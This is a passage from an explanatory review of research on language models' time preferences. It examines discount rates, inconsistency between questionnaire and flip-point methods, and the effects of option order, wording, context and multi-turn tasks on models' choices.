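| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
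| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

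Most of these rates are close to what a bank might pay or charge. Newer models tend to be more reliable. The 15 models that took the version with a stated interest rate chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain much of the variation. Differences in settings might explain some of it, because the researchers used each provider's defaults. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, while the newer Claude models did not use extended thinking.

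GPT-5's rate hardly depends on the delay, as expected of an exponential discounter. GPT-4o's rate halves between one month and six months and then stays about the same, which doesn't match the hyperbola that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o. A hyperbola through its one-month rate would give about 12 per cent at six months and one year, and 10 per cent at five years. The rates in the table are 6.4, 5.7 and 6.0 per cent. The two experiments used different prompts and amounts, and possibly different versions of GPT-4o, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

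For 10 of the 16 models, the one-month rate is the highest of the four or tied for highest. But a small sum over a short delay becomes a large annual rate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-month rate of 24.8 per cent means that it treated about $102 in a month as equal to $100 now. For GPT-5, the equivalent amount was about $100.45. A flat $1 for any wait, plus 11 per cent annual interest, would roughly reproduce Gemini's first three rates, but not its lower five-year rate. *EconEvals* similarly suggests that models may be allowing for the inconvenience of a delayed payment.

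Gemini's explanations support this reading. In one of 20 runs, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need cash or forget to claim the money, that the payer might default, and that $5 was not worth the trouble. Agent (c), the invented agent who distrusted the researcher but still kept to its plans, had some of the same doubts. A model whose choices reflect those doubts could look present-biased here without being inconsistent over time.

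### Waiting longer for less

In *Sparks of Rationality*, the researchers varied the delay and the premium together. The premium is the extra money as a percentage of the sooner payment. They fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An impatient chooser should have a positive b₂, and a negative b₁ because a longer wait makes the later payment less attractive. The model is equally likely to choose either payment when the sum in brackets is zero, which happens at a premium of −(b₀ + b₁ × delay)/b₂. If b₁ and b₂ have the expected signs, this premium rises with the delay.

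For most of the models, the fitted surface did not have the expected shape. The premium Qwen3-4B required as compensation for waiting fell as the delay grew, even when the model reasoned before answering. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, was the clearest exception, and its required premium rose with the delay whether or not it reasoned first.

The choice of questions may have made the formula harder to fit. In one set of trials, the researchers cycled through seven delays as they raised the sooner amount. Their example prompt offers $11 today or $25 in seven days, a premium of 127 per cent. If they assigned the delays in order, the longest waits came with the smallest premiums. That would make it harder to separate the effects of delay and premium, although a second set of trials combined amounts and delays more fully. A surface with the wrong slope is weak evidence that a model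 prefers longer waits. More likely, the model had no steady trade-off for the formula to describe.

### A questionnaire and a search that disagree

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* contains a sharper disagreement, because the researchers used two methods on the same model, Qwen3-4B. They told the model it was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, and had it answer "now" or "later". They always took the most likely token, so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

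The first method was a 27-item questionnaire that Kirby and colleagues had used in 1999 to compare heroin users with other people. It works as follows:

1. Each item offers a smaller payment today or a larger one later. One item offers $31 today or $85 in seven days.
2. For each item, the researcher calculates the hyperbolic k at which the two payments are equally good. Here it is (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.249 per day. Someone who waits has a k below 0.249, and someone who takes the $31 has a k above it.
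3. The researcher tries a range of values for k and counts how many of the 27 answers each one predicts. The value that predicts the most is the estimate.

Qwen3-4B's estimated k was 0.0025, which predicts 24 of its 27 answers. The human control group's k was 0.013. At these values, the model would accept $125 in 100 days in place of $100 today, while a typical person would need $230.

The second method looks for the exact amount at which the model changes its answer:

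1. The researcher keeps today's payment and the delay from a questionnaire item and varies only the later payment, up to 20 times today's amount.
2. Each new question halves the remaining range. If the range for the $31 item runs from $31 to $620, the first question offers about $325. If the model waits, the next offers about $178, and if it doesn't, about $473.
3. This continues until the researcher finds the dollar amount at which "now" becomes "later", the flip point.
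4. The same formula as before converts that amount into a k for the item.

The search found a flip point for 26 of the 27 items. The mean k for those 26 items was 0.076, about 30 times the questionnaire's estimate, and the median was 0.018.

The two results can differ this much even if the model never contradicts itself, because a questionnaire answer only puts k above or below a certain value. Here is an invented example with three items:

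| k at which the item's payments are equal | Answer | k at the flip point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Now | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | Later | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | Later | 0.09 |

Any k between 0.001 and 0.01 predicts all three answers, so the questionnaire method gives a value in the middle, about 0.003. The flip points give an average k of about 0.04. Each flip point agrees with the answer beside it, but no single k matches all three flip points. So a high consistency score on the questionnaire doesn't show that a model has one discount rate.

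The mean is also sensitive to extreme items, and the largest k from Qwen3-4B's search was 0.657. The median from that search, 0.018, is close to the human figure of 0.013, but this doesn't show that the model is about as patient as people. The human figure comes from the questionnaire, and a search for people's flip points might also give a different figure.

The researchers treat a one-dollar change's ability to reverse a decision as a sign that the model lacks a coherent preference. A reversal alone is weak evidence, since anyone with a definite switching point changes their answer somewhere, and Halevy's lists rely on this. The model's switching points are better evidence because they imply such different discount rates from one item to the next.

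Models' measured patience also differs between studies. The questionnaire gave Claude and Gemini a k of 0.0016, which the researchers describe as extreme patience. A model with that k would take $100 now over anything less than about $129 in six months. The six-month offers in *EconEvals* stopped at $115, so it would have refused them all. Yet the Claude and Gemini models in that study switched to the later payment at about $102 to $106. The prompts differed and the model versions may have too, but a k described as extremely patient on the questionnaire would look very impatient by the standards of *EconEvals*.

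### What written reasoning does

The researchers repeated the questionnaire items and the search while letting the models write up to 200 tokens of reasoning before each answer. Qwen3-4B became much less willing to wait, and the number of items with a flip point fell from 26 to 10. The model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, turning down a return of 1,900 per cent. It repeatedly wrote that immediate money "can be useful for immediate needs or opportunities", and at one point cited inflation as a reason not to wait seven days.

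The mean k, however, fell from 0.076 to 0.043, which makes the model look more patient, because the average leaves out items with no flip point. If a model refuses even 20 times today's amount, its k must be above 19 divided by the delay in days, which is 2.7 for a one-week wait and 0.119 for a 160-day wait. If all 17 missing items were refusals of this kind, the median of the full set would be one of them, which would put it far above the reported 0.037. Comparing two dates this way therefore requires counting the missing items as well as averaging the others.

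Qwen3-8B changed in the opposite direction, from 8 items with a flip point to 12. This change is harder to interpret. The researchers describe a missing flip point as extreme present bias, but a model that always chooses to wait also has no flip point.

This seems to have happened when they told Qwen3-8B that it was a heroin user in treatment and let it reason. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, and 14 items had no flip point. It had taken the immediate money on only five items, so on at least nine of those 14 it had accepted the later payment at the ordinary amount. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control. The heroin users in the original study were less patient than other people, so the model was probably playing someone determined to recover.

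A model's answer doesn't always follow from its reasoning. Offered $14 today or $280 in 19 days, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer the $14 and then answered "later". On another item, it gave nearly identical arguments for taking $47 today whether the alternative was $924 or $925, but answered "now" in the first case and "later" in the second. In a similar case in *Sparks of Rationality*, a model reasoned that it should be indifferent between $20 and $30 because it couldn't receive money, and then picked the $30. So a model's choices may change between June and July even if its explanation stays the same.

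These results come from two small models in one family. All 16 models in *EconEvals* also explained their choices, and most switched to waiting at modest interest rates, so writing out reasons doesn't generally make models refuse to wait.

### Where the choice forms inside a model

The same researchers also looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version that answers without a separate reasoning stage. It processes text through 36 layers in sequence, numbered 0 to 35. In one experiment, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. It took the larger sum when the prompt set no deadline and the smaller one when the prompt asked for the greatest benefit within eight months. The researchers then copied internal values from the run with the deadline into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 20 barely affected the choice, but copying at layer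 24 almost completely switched it to the smaller sum. Several other methods also pointed to layers 17 to 35, particularly layer 24's attention component, which brings in information from earlier in the text. The preference became clear just as the model finished processing the user's message, before it wrote anything. Much of this activity may concern the deadline, though. Without one, fewer components mattered, mainly attention in layers 21 and 22.

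To change the preference directly, the researchers took the average difference in internal values between long-term and immediate choices and added it, at various strengths, while the model was running. The best setting, at layer 22, made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to immediate ones, by a measure based on the average probability of each token. Subtracting it favoured immediate answers. Text quality declined at higher strengths. The internal values therefore affect the choice rather than just correlating with it. But the measure is not a discount rate, and it doesn't show how many dollars the model's switching point would move. Finding the same layers at work in a pinned model a month later would not be evidence of a stable preference either, because the model's weights could not have changed.

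### Which studies can test stationarity

Most of these experiments asked only about choices between money now and money later. Testing stationarity also requires a matching question about two future payments.

| Experiment | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Now | In 1 to 60 months |
| *EconEvals* | Now | In 1 month to 5 years |
| Questionnaire and flip-point search | Today | Days or months later |
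| *Sparks of Rationality*, second set of trials | Today, or in 14 or 28 days | In 14, 28 or 42 days |
| *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, list in the transcript | In 1 week | In 4 weeks |

*Sparks of Rationality* has the data to test whether the starting date affects a model's choices, but doesn't use them that way. The researchers asked about seven pairs of amounts, such as $20 and $25, each with three pairs of payment dates: today or in 14 days, in 14 or 28 days, and in 28 or 42 days. The gap is always two weeks, so a model with stationary preferences should choose the later payment equally often in all three cases. But the fitted formula includes only the gap between the payments, so it assumes that the starting date makes no difference. Comparing the three sets of answers directly would test that assumption without any new queries.

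*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* uses a list of choices between up to 20 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. In the transcript, the chatbot chose the sooner payment when it was 17 cents or more and switched to the later one at 16, so it required between 18 and 25 per cent more to wait the extra three weeks. The matching list would offer up to 20 cents today or 20 cents in three weeks. The chatbot also called the payment due in a week "the immediate reward". If it treats whichever payment comes first as immediate, it could give the same answers to both lists without using the dates.

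*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and *Behavioral Economics of AI*, both described earlier, include choices where both payments are in the future as well as choices involving money now. For a model that has no memory and no access to the date, such a comparison also predicts later choices, but only if nobody changes the system.

A test run on a single date can't check that last condition. GPT-5's reliability score of 0.98 means its answers followed a clear pattern when the researchers collected them. If OpenAI had later changed the serving system so that GPT-5 switched at $108 instead of $105 for a one-year wait, a new test could have produced the same score. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.4 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus's 5.3 per cent isn't evidence of a changing preference either, because these are separate models and the researchers measured each only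 once.

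## Effects of wording, order and context

A researcher comparing a model's answers in June and July can easily change the prompt as well as the date, for example by swapping the order of the two payments or editing the wording. Experiments run on a single day show how much such changes can affect the model's choice when the trade-off stays the same.

### Swapping the two payments

In one experiment in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, researchers asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). They used every combination of the three larger sums, ten deadline settings (including none), eight descriptions of the situation, two sets of labels (a and b, or x and y) and both orders of the options, for a total of 960 prompts per model. The table covers the 96 prompts with no deadline,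 half of which put the later payment second.

| Model | Chose the later payment when it came second | Chose it when it came first | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Sonnet's pooled figure of 55 per cent, which looks like a very slight preference for waiting, could also come from random choice or from firm preferences that differ between situations. A model that chose at random on every prompt, with a 55 per cent chance of picking the later payment, would give the same answer in both orders about half the time (0.55² + 0.45²). If the model had firm preferences, swapping the options would change none of its answers.

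Sonnet usually chose whichever option came second. It chose the later payment on 45 of 48 prompts when that payment was listed second, but on only 8 of the same 48 when it was listed first. Its choice therefore changed with the order on at least 37 prompts, so its order stability was at most 23 per cent.

If a researcher put the later payment second in June and first in July, Sonnet would seem to have lost nearly all its willingness to wait. Pooling the results from both orders prevents this mistake but can hide a large change in behavior. If an update removed the model's tendency to favor the second option, and the model then chose the later payment 55 per cent of the time in either order, the pooled figure would be the same as before.

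Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, remove the effect of position by averaging log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of later-payment choices to sooner-payment choices. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds in one order and subtracts it in the other, the preference is half the sum of the two log-odds, and the effect of position is half their difference. Sonnet's log-odds are 2.71 and −1.61, which gives a preference of 0.55 and a position effect of 2.16. For Opus, the preference is 2.77 and the position effect is only 0.37.

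After this correction, Sonnet would choose the later payment about 63 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because the 48 prompts mix different amounts and situations, and the effect of option order may vary between them. Buchanan and Foster found that even the favoured position can change. When they tested choices between investments, Qwen3-8B chose the first option slightly more often on one set of questions and the second much more often on another.

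### Adding a deadline

The other 864 prompts for each model set a deadline between one month and 50 years away. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a model that takes the deadline into account should choose it whichever option comes first. The next table shows how often four models made the same choice in both orders.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
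|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 31% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

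Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 seems to choose consistently when the question has no deadline. With a two-year deadline, it always took the first option, so its choice changed every time the options were swapped. Passing an order check on one version of a question is therefore little evidence that a model will pass on another version, even if the payments are identical.

The larger sum always arrived in ten years. Opus chose the $20,000 for every deadline under ten years and the larger sum almost every time from ten years on. The researchers describe this as a crude cutoff and not real reasoning about when the money arrives, but their data can't show that, because correct reasoning would produce the same cutoff. Moving the payment to seven years would distinguish the two explanations.

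Changing the labels had little effect on most models, except at some deadlines between one and five years. The eight descriptions of the situation, which presented the decision as one for an individual, the head of a household or a committee, or asked the model to emphasise something such as long-term thinking, had a larger effect. For some models, the share of later-payment choices differed by more than 20 percentage points between the descriptions that produced the most and the fewest of them, but for others it barely changed. Part of this difference may come from models following instructions, since a request for long-term thinking is a reason to choose the later payment.

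### Close choices and clear ones

Order may matter only when a model has little reason to prefer either option. Buchanan and Foster tested this on seven models whose answer probabilities they could read directly. The models chose between pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. Every pair appeared in both orders, so if a model chose the portfolio listed first both times, or the one listed second both times, its choice depended on position.

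This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons in which the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier. When the two portfolios were equally good by the model's estimated preferences, the figure was 42 per cent.

Qwen3-14B's average bias towards the first option was about 1.4 in log-odds. With that bias, if the model is indifferent between two portfolios, it chooses the first one 80 per cent of the time. If it prefers one portfolio by 4 in log-odds, it chooses that portfolio more than 99 per cent of the time when it comes first and 93 per cent when it comes second. The order changes the model's most likely answer only when its preference is weaker than the bias.

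The choices about $20,000 fit this explanation for some models. GPT-5.4 always chose the later payment when it was $300,000 or $500,000, so the order affected its choices only at $100,000, or growth of about 18 per cent a year. At that amount, GPT-5.4 chose the later payment on 12 of 16 prompts when the payment was listed second and on 8 of 16 when it was listed first. The results for Opus follow the same pattern.

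The order changed at least 37 of Sonnet's 48 choices. There were only 16 choices for each amount, so at least five of those that changed were about $500,000. Waiting for that sum means growth of about 40 per cent a year. These could be close choices only if Sonnet was nearly indifferent over a very wide range of returns, and then its switching point would be too imprecise to be worth measuring twice.

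This matters for repeated tests because the most useful questions are near the switching point, where order also has the most influence.

### Rewording the question

Buchanan and Foster also described the same portfolios in ordinary sentences, in a compact list and in sentences with different verbs, and estimated how much extra return each model required for taking more risk. By their estimates, a small Llama model with eight billion parameters would exchange a portfolio with a 5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 10 per cent for one with a standard deviation of 20 per cent if the new return was at least 8.1 per cent. With the compact list, 5.05 per cent was enough. For Gemma 4, a larger and newer model, the figure stayed between 6.4 and 6.6 per cent in all three versions. Sensitivity to wording therefore differs between models, so a researcher has to measure it for the model being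 tested.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others affected every model's choice between the original two, though it should not have. The size of the effect varied greatly. Letting models explain their reasoning first did not remove position effects. Of the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, three favoured the first option more strongly and the fourth switched to favouring the second.

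Changing the type of question can have larger effects than changing a few words. Ford and colleagues tested six models on 48 pairs of flights, flats and hotel rooms. They asked each model for a separate price for each item, and also for the difference in price between the two. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 per cent of pairs, and clearly implied opposite choices in 2 to 13 per cent.

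Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest detectable disagreements of the six models, but it was not the most consistent. Its errors on hotel rooms were the largest, averaging 45 per cent of the price. Its answers probably varied so much between runs that 15 repetitions were too few to establish many of the disagreements. A test that counts only statistically significant changes can make a noisy model look more stable than a precise one.

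Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of rewording in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a study of hotel bookings. They had three models choose a room from each of 240 pairs, then used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to every feature and to the price. Dividing a feature's weight by the price's weight gives the amount the model would pay for that feature.

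Swapping the two rooms lowered the amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for a harbour view from HK$511 to HK$193, and raised the amount for GPT-4o from HK$116 to HK$365. The amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little, from HK$264 to HK$241. Some of this is estimation error, since GPT-4o's first figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Quoting prices in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars mostly made little difference.

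Longer descriptions had a clearer effect. When Reusens and colleagues added praise for the harbour view, Gemini's valuation roughly doubled and the other two models' valuations more than quadrupled. Cutting the description of the hotel club roughly halved what all three would pay for access. The researchers reasonably warn that hotels could exploit this by writing more flattering descriptions. But the added text mentioned famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, and the cut text mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. A guest might sensibly pay more after learning about these things. To test length alone, the researchers would have needed to add words that gave no information about the room.

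### Good reasons to change an answer

A shift in the model's answer is an artefact if the prompt change that caused it would give a good adviser no reason to recommend something different to the same user. Shifts caused by reordering or relabelling the options are artefacts. Shifts caused by information about the user's finances usually are not, and a model that ignored this information would give stable but useless advice.

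Such information can also show how far the answer should move. Suppose a user can take $100 now or a larger sum in a month, and the prompt adds that the user owes $100 on a credit card charging 2 per cent a month. Repaying the debt now saves $2 in interest, so the switching point should be at least $102. If it was $101 before, a move to $102 is sensible. A move to $130 is in the right direction, but what the user said doesn't justify most of it.

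*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tests whether models can follow a direct instruction about patience. The researchers told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then gave them the list of choices between up to 20 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. They converted each switching point into a discount factor. A model's score was its average factor under the future-oriented instruction minus its average under the present-oriented one. The factors ranged from 0.62 to 0.95, so the highest possible score was 0.33. A model that ignored the instructions would score zero, and one that did the opposite would score below zero.

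Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the maximum. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also put more weight on the future when told to act as a finance minister and less when told to imagine a national disaster. None of the 12 models responded noticeably to being told they were a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe.

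The answer format may explain some of the failures. Each model had to reply with a single number from 1 to 8, marking the first line where it would choose the later payment. Switching early is a sign of patience, so a future-oriented model had to give a low number. A model that loosely connected "future" with higher numbers would get a negative score even if it would have made the individual choices correctly. The instruction to return only a number may also have favoured the two successful models, both of which can reason before they reply.

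A single number also can't show that a model would switch back and forth, or that it would take the sooner payment on every line. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same number in every trial, so they would pass any test of stability over time. But a model that tends towards a particular number would give the same result without comparing the payments.

Reusens and colleagues found that models can also respond too strongly to a user's circumstances. They told the models that the user was either a student travelling as cheaply as possible or a business traveller whose company paid for everything. For the student, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models nearly always did. For the business traveller, the amount Gemini would apparently pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200.

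The estimate of HK$92,562 is so large because the researchers calculate it by dividing the weight on club access by the weight on price. A traveller who isn't paying has little reason to care about price, and as the weight on price approaches zero, the result grows without limit. Gemini's choices therefore changed in a reasonable direction, but the estimate has no useful meaning as a price. An estimated discount rate can fail in the same way if a model stops responding to the size of the later payment.

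Examples of a user's earlier choices had a similar effect. After seeing three cases in which the user took the more expensive room, the models valued club access at 6 to 10 times the original amount. Three choices between randomly generated rooms are weak evidence for such a large increase, although such a user may well care less about saving money.

### The task around the question

In ordinary use, a model often makes choices while doing another task, such as writing an article. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task affects the choice. They gave five models the same questions in five settings: with no task, or as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

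In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, including which had "better vibes" and which had a higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues then compared every pair of settings for each model and quality. The models' choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of these 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest Llama model was the least.

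They also tested the effects of paraphrasing and temperature on Llama 3.3 70B. The setting made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons for this model too, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10 per cent and changing the temperature in 5 per cent. A test at the usual 5 per cent significance level gives about that many false positives when nothing has changed, so temperature may have had no effect. A result that stays the same when the question is paraphrased may therefore still change when the task does.

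Without a task, all five models ranked richer countries higher than they did on average across the settings, so leaving the task out doesn't produce a neutral result either. Most tests of time preference present a choice between two payments without a task, and a model may choose differently when the same choice comes up while it is drafting a savings plan.

### The date in the prompt

Today's date is the most important context for a test over time. Zahran et al. and Sanz-Guerrero et al. ran experiments that changed only the date, but their results don't show how often changing the date would reverse a model's choice between payments.

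The deadlines in the $20,000 experiment are no substitute for changing the current date, because a deadline changes which payment is useful, while a new current date changes only how far away both payments are. However, adding a deadline of one, two or five years reduced Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's order stability from 92 per cent to 6 per cent or less, which suggests that a new date might also change how strongly a model favours one position. If the later payment always came second, and the model favoured the second position more strongly on 29 June than on 1 June, it would seem to have become more patient. Reporting the results for each order separately at both dates would reveal this.

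### Does a model have one set of values?

These findings bear on a wider dispute. Mazeika and colleagues, whose experiment on discounting appeared in the previous section, argue that large models have coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving a life, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their method, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and the model chooses A over B with probability

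P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal averages give 50 per cent, and a larger gap gives a more predictable choice. The fit improved as models became more capable. According to Trhlik and colleagues, it also held up when Mazeika's team translated the questions, changed the labels or put unrelated text in front of them.

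Trhlik and colleagues object that none of these checks changed what the model was doing. They repeated the method with 50 outcomes in their five settings and fitted separate utilities for each setting. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another also varied, and for a typical pair the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest.

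That figure compares the two most extreme settings, so it overstates the usual instability. Between two random settings, the typical difference was a factor of about 1.55. Ratios also become unreliable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, which probably accounts for some of the largest shifts. Even so, the number of dollars a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of almost two.

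Averaging over both orders works well against position effects, and someone who believes in coherent values can argue that it removes the arbitrary part of each answer. Buchanan and Foster found that, after such averaging, their 12 models always favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk, and rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced such a cycle, even though its choices about $20,000 depended on order. But a user who asks once still gets a reply with the position effect in it. Averaging also doesn't address the findings of Trhlik and colleagues, who used both orders too.

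Another reply is that ranks change mainly among outcomes of nearly equal value. The high overall correlation and the stable rankings of extreme events such as nuclear war support this. But it does much less to explain why the value placed on a life would almost double, since that change doesn't involve a near-tie.

A model's values could stay the same while the right choice changes with its role. A lawyer can argue for different clients without changing values, and a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what suits that kind of post. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' preferences shifted or only their guesses about what the user wanted. But some of the shifts are hard to justify this way. In school essays, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there, though nothing about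 a school essay seems to call for that ranking. It did so for none of the regions in news articles, Reddit posts or the setting with no task.

If the role matters, anyone making a claim about a model's values has to specify the role. The evidence that a broad ordering holds across tasks is stronger than the evidence that exchange rates do. A discount factor is an exchange rate between money next year and money today. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test delayed payments, but their results suggest that a discount factor measured in one role may not hold in another. The researcher who asks again in July should therefore keep both the role and the wording the same.

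The role a model is asked to play doesn't justify every change in its stated preferences. An adviser, a novelist and a finance minister may have different reasons to wait for a larger payment, but none has a reason to prefer whichever payment is listed second.

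## Choices over a long conversation or task

Asking each question in a new session keeps a model's earlier answers from influencing its later ones. In a long conversation or task, the model receives everything it has already written along with each new message. "Later" here means a later step, or a later session that starts with notes from an earlier one. Even with fixed weights, the model is now also responding to its own history.

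### Twenty chances to take the reward

In the marshmallow test, psychologists at Stanford left small children alone with one treat and promised them a second if they waited. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave language models the same choice over 20 simulated minutes. At each of 20 steps, a message announced that another minute had gone by, though no real time passed, and the model had to reply "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". A model that ate ended the run with one marshmallow, and a model that waited through every step got two. The researchers ran the task 84,540 times with models from eight families, all released in 2025 or earlier.

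The study used survival curves, a tool from medical research, to show when models gave in. The curve gives the share of runs still waiting after each step. If 100 runs begin and six end at the first step, the curve drops to 94 per cent. If two of the remaining 94 end at the next step, it drops to 92 per cent. The risk of a remaining run ending at that step, called the hazard, is 2/94, or about 2.1 per cent.

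In the experiment, 14,025 runs ended early, about 17 per cent of the total. Around 6 per cent of runs ended at the first opportunity, and after that the share still running fell slowly. Of the 13,780 early endings whose stated reasons the researchers could classify, 4,545 came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and only 15 from GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's early endings mostly came in the first few minutes, while Llama-3.1-8B's risk of ending early rose a second time near the end of the run.

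The paper also gives a median of about 17 steps for the runs that ended early, which doesn't fit its other figures. If half of those runs had lasted at least 17 steps, the average over all runs would be above 17, but the paper reports 16.5. The curves are a better guide to timing than this median.

The runs most likely to give in leave first, so the remaining runs are more patient on average even if no run has changed. A steep drop followed by a slow decline therefore doesn't show that models become more patient as they wait.

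Bogdanov and colleagues varied the prompt in several ways. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of eating at any given step. For example, if an adult character had a 1 per cent chance of eating at some step, a child character, with odds 8.65 times as high, would have a chance of about 8 per cent.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the odds of eating |
|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | × 8.65 |
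| Senior instead of adult | × 5.60 |
| Craves marshmallows, instead of no stated liking | × 4.2 |
| Must question itself before replying, instead of may | × 1.10 |
| Alone, instead of seeing what others do | × 0.99 |

Seeing others' choices did not measurably change when models gave in, but it did change their explanations. In a shared room, models cited what others were doing in about 5 per cent of early endings. Requiring a model to question itself made it slightly more likely to eat, and more likely to justify eating by weighing the pros and cons.

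The assigned persona had by far the largest effect. When the researchers removed the personas, almost every run waited to the end. A model told it is a child who craves marshmallows may eat one because a child in a story would. Similarly, nearly 20 per cent of the models that gave in during the last six minutes mentioned tiredness or something like it. The researchers think models learned this way of talking from human accounts of willpower, since no part of the model gets tired.

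### Comparing a plan with a later choice

Suppose a model waits 11 times and eats the marshmallow at step 12. This isn't enough to show time inconsistency, which requires a change in how the model ranks two rewards with fixed dates. The researchers didn't ask at the start whether the model would rather have one marshmallow at step 12 or two at the end, so there is no earlier ranking to compare with the choice.

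Chance alone can produce late failures. A model with a constant 1 per cent chance of eating at each step will eat in about 18 per cent of 20-step runs (1 − 0.99²⁰), close to the overall rate in the experiment. If such a model eats at step 12, it has sampled an unlikely reply, and its probabilities are the same as they were at step 1.

Present bias is a poor explanation for giving in late. The single marshmallow is available immediately at every step, so it always has the same extra weight, while the wait for two keeps shrinking. If two marshmallows were worth another 19 minutes of waiting at step 1, they should be worth another eight at step 12. A present-biased agent with steady preferences would either eat the single marshmallow at the start or wait for two. A late failure that isn't due to chance suggests that something changed along the way, as it did for agent (b), the invented agent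 whose discount factor fell between sessions.

To test for inconsistency, a researcher could ask the model before the first step, "If you reach step 12, will you eat the marshmallow or keep waiting?" and compare its answers with what it does in runs that reach step 12. The researcher can ask the question in one copy of the conversation and run the task in another. Otherwise, the model might follow its plan only because the plan is in the conversation.

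Suppose the model says it would eat at step 12 in 2 per cent of the copies. If it then eats in 2 per cent of the runs that reach that step, there is no sign of inconsistency, but a rate of 15 per cent would mean something has changed. When the model is alone in the room, all it learns from outside is that the minutes are passing, as the rules said they would, so its own earlier replies are the most likely cause. Researchers could check this by running a third group of sessions that start at step 12 with the same rules but no transcript.

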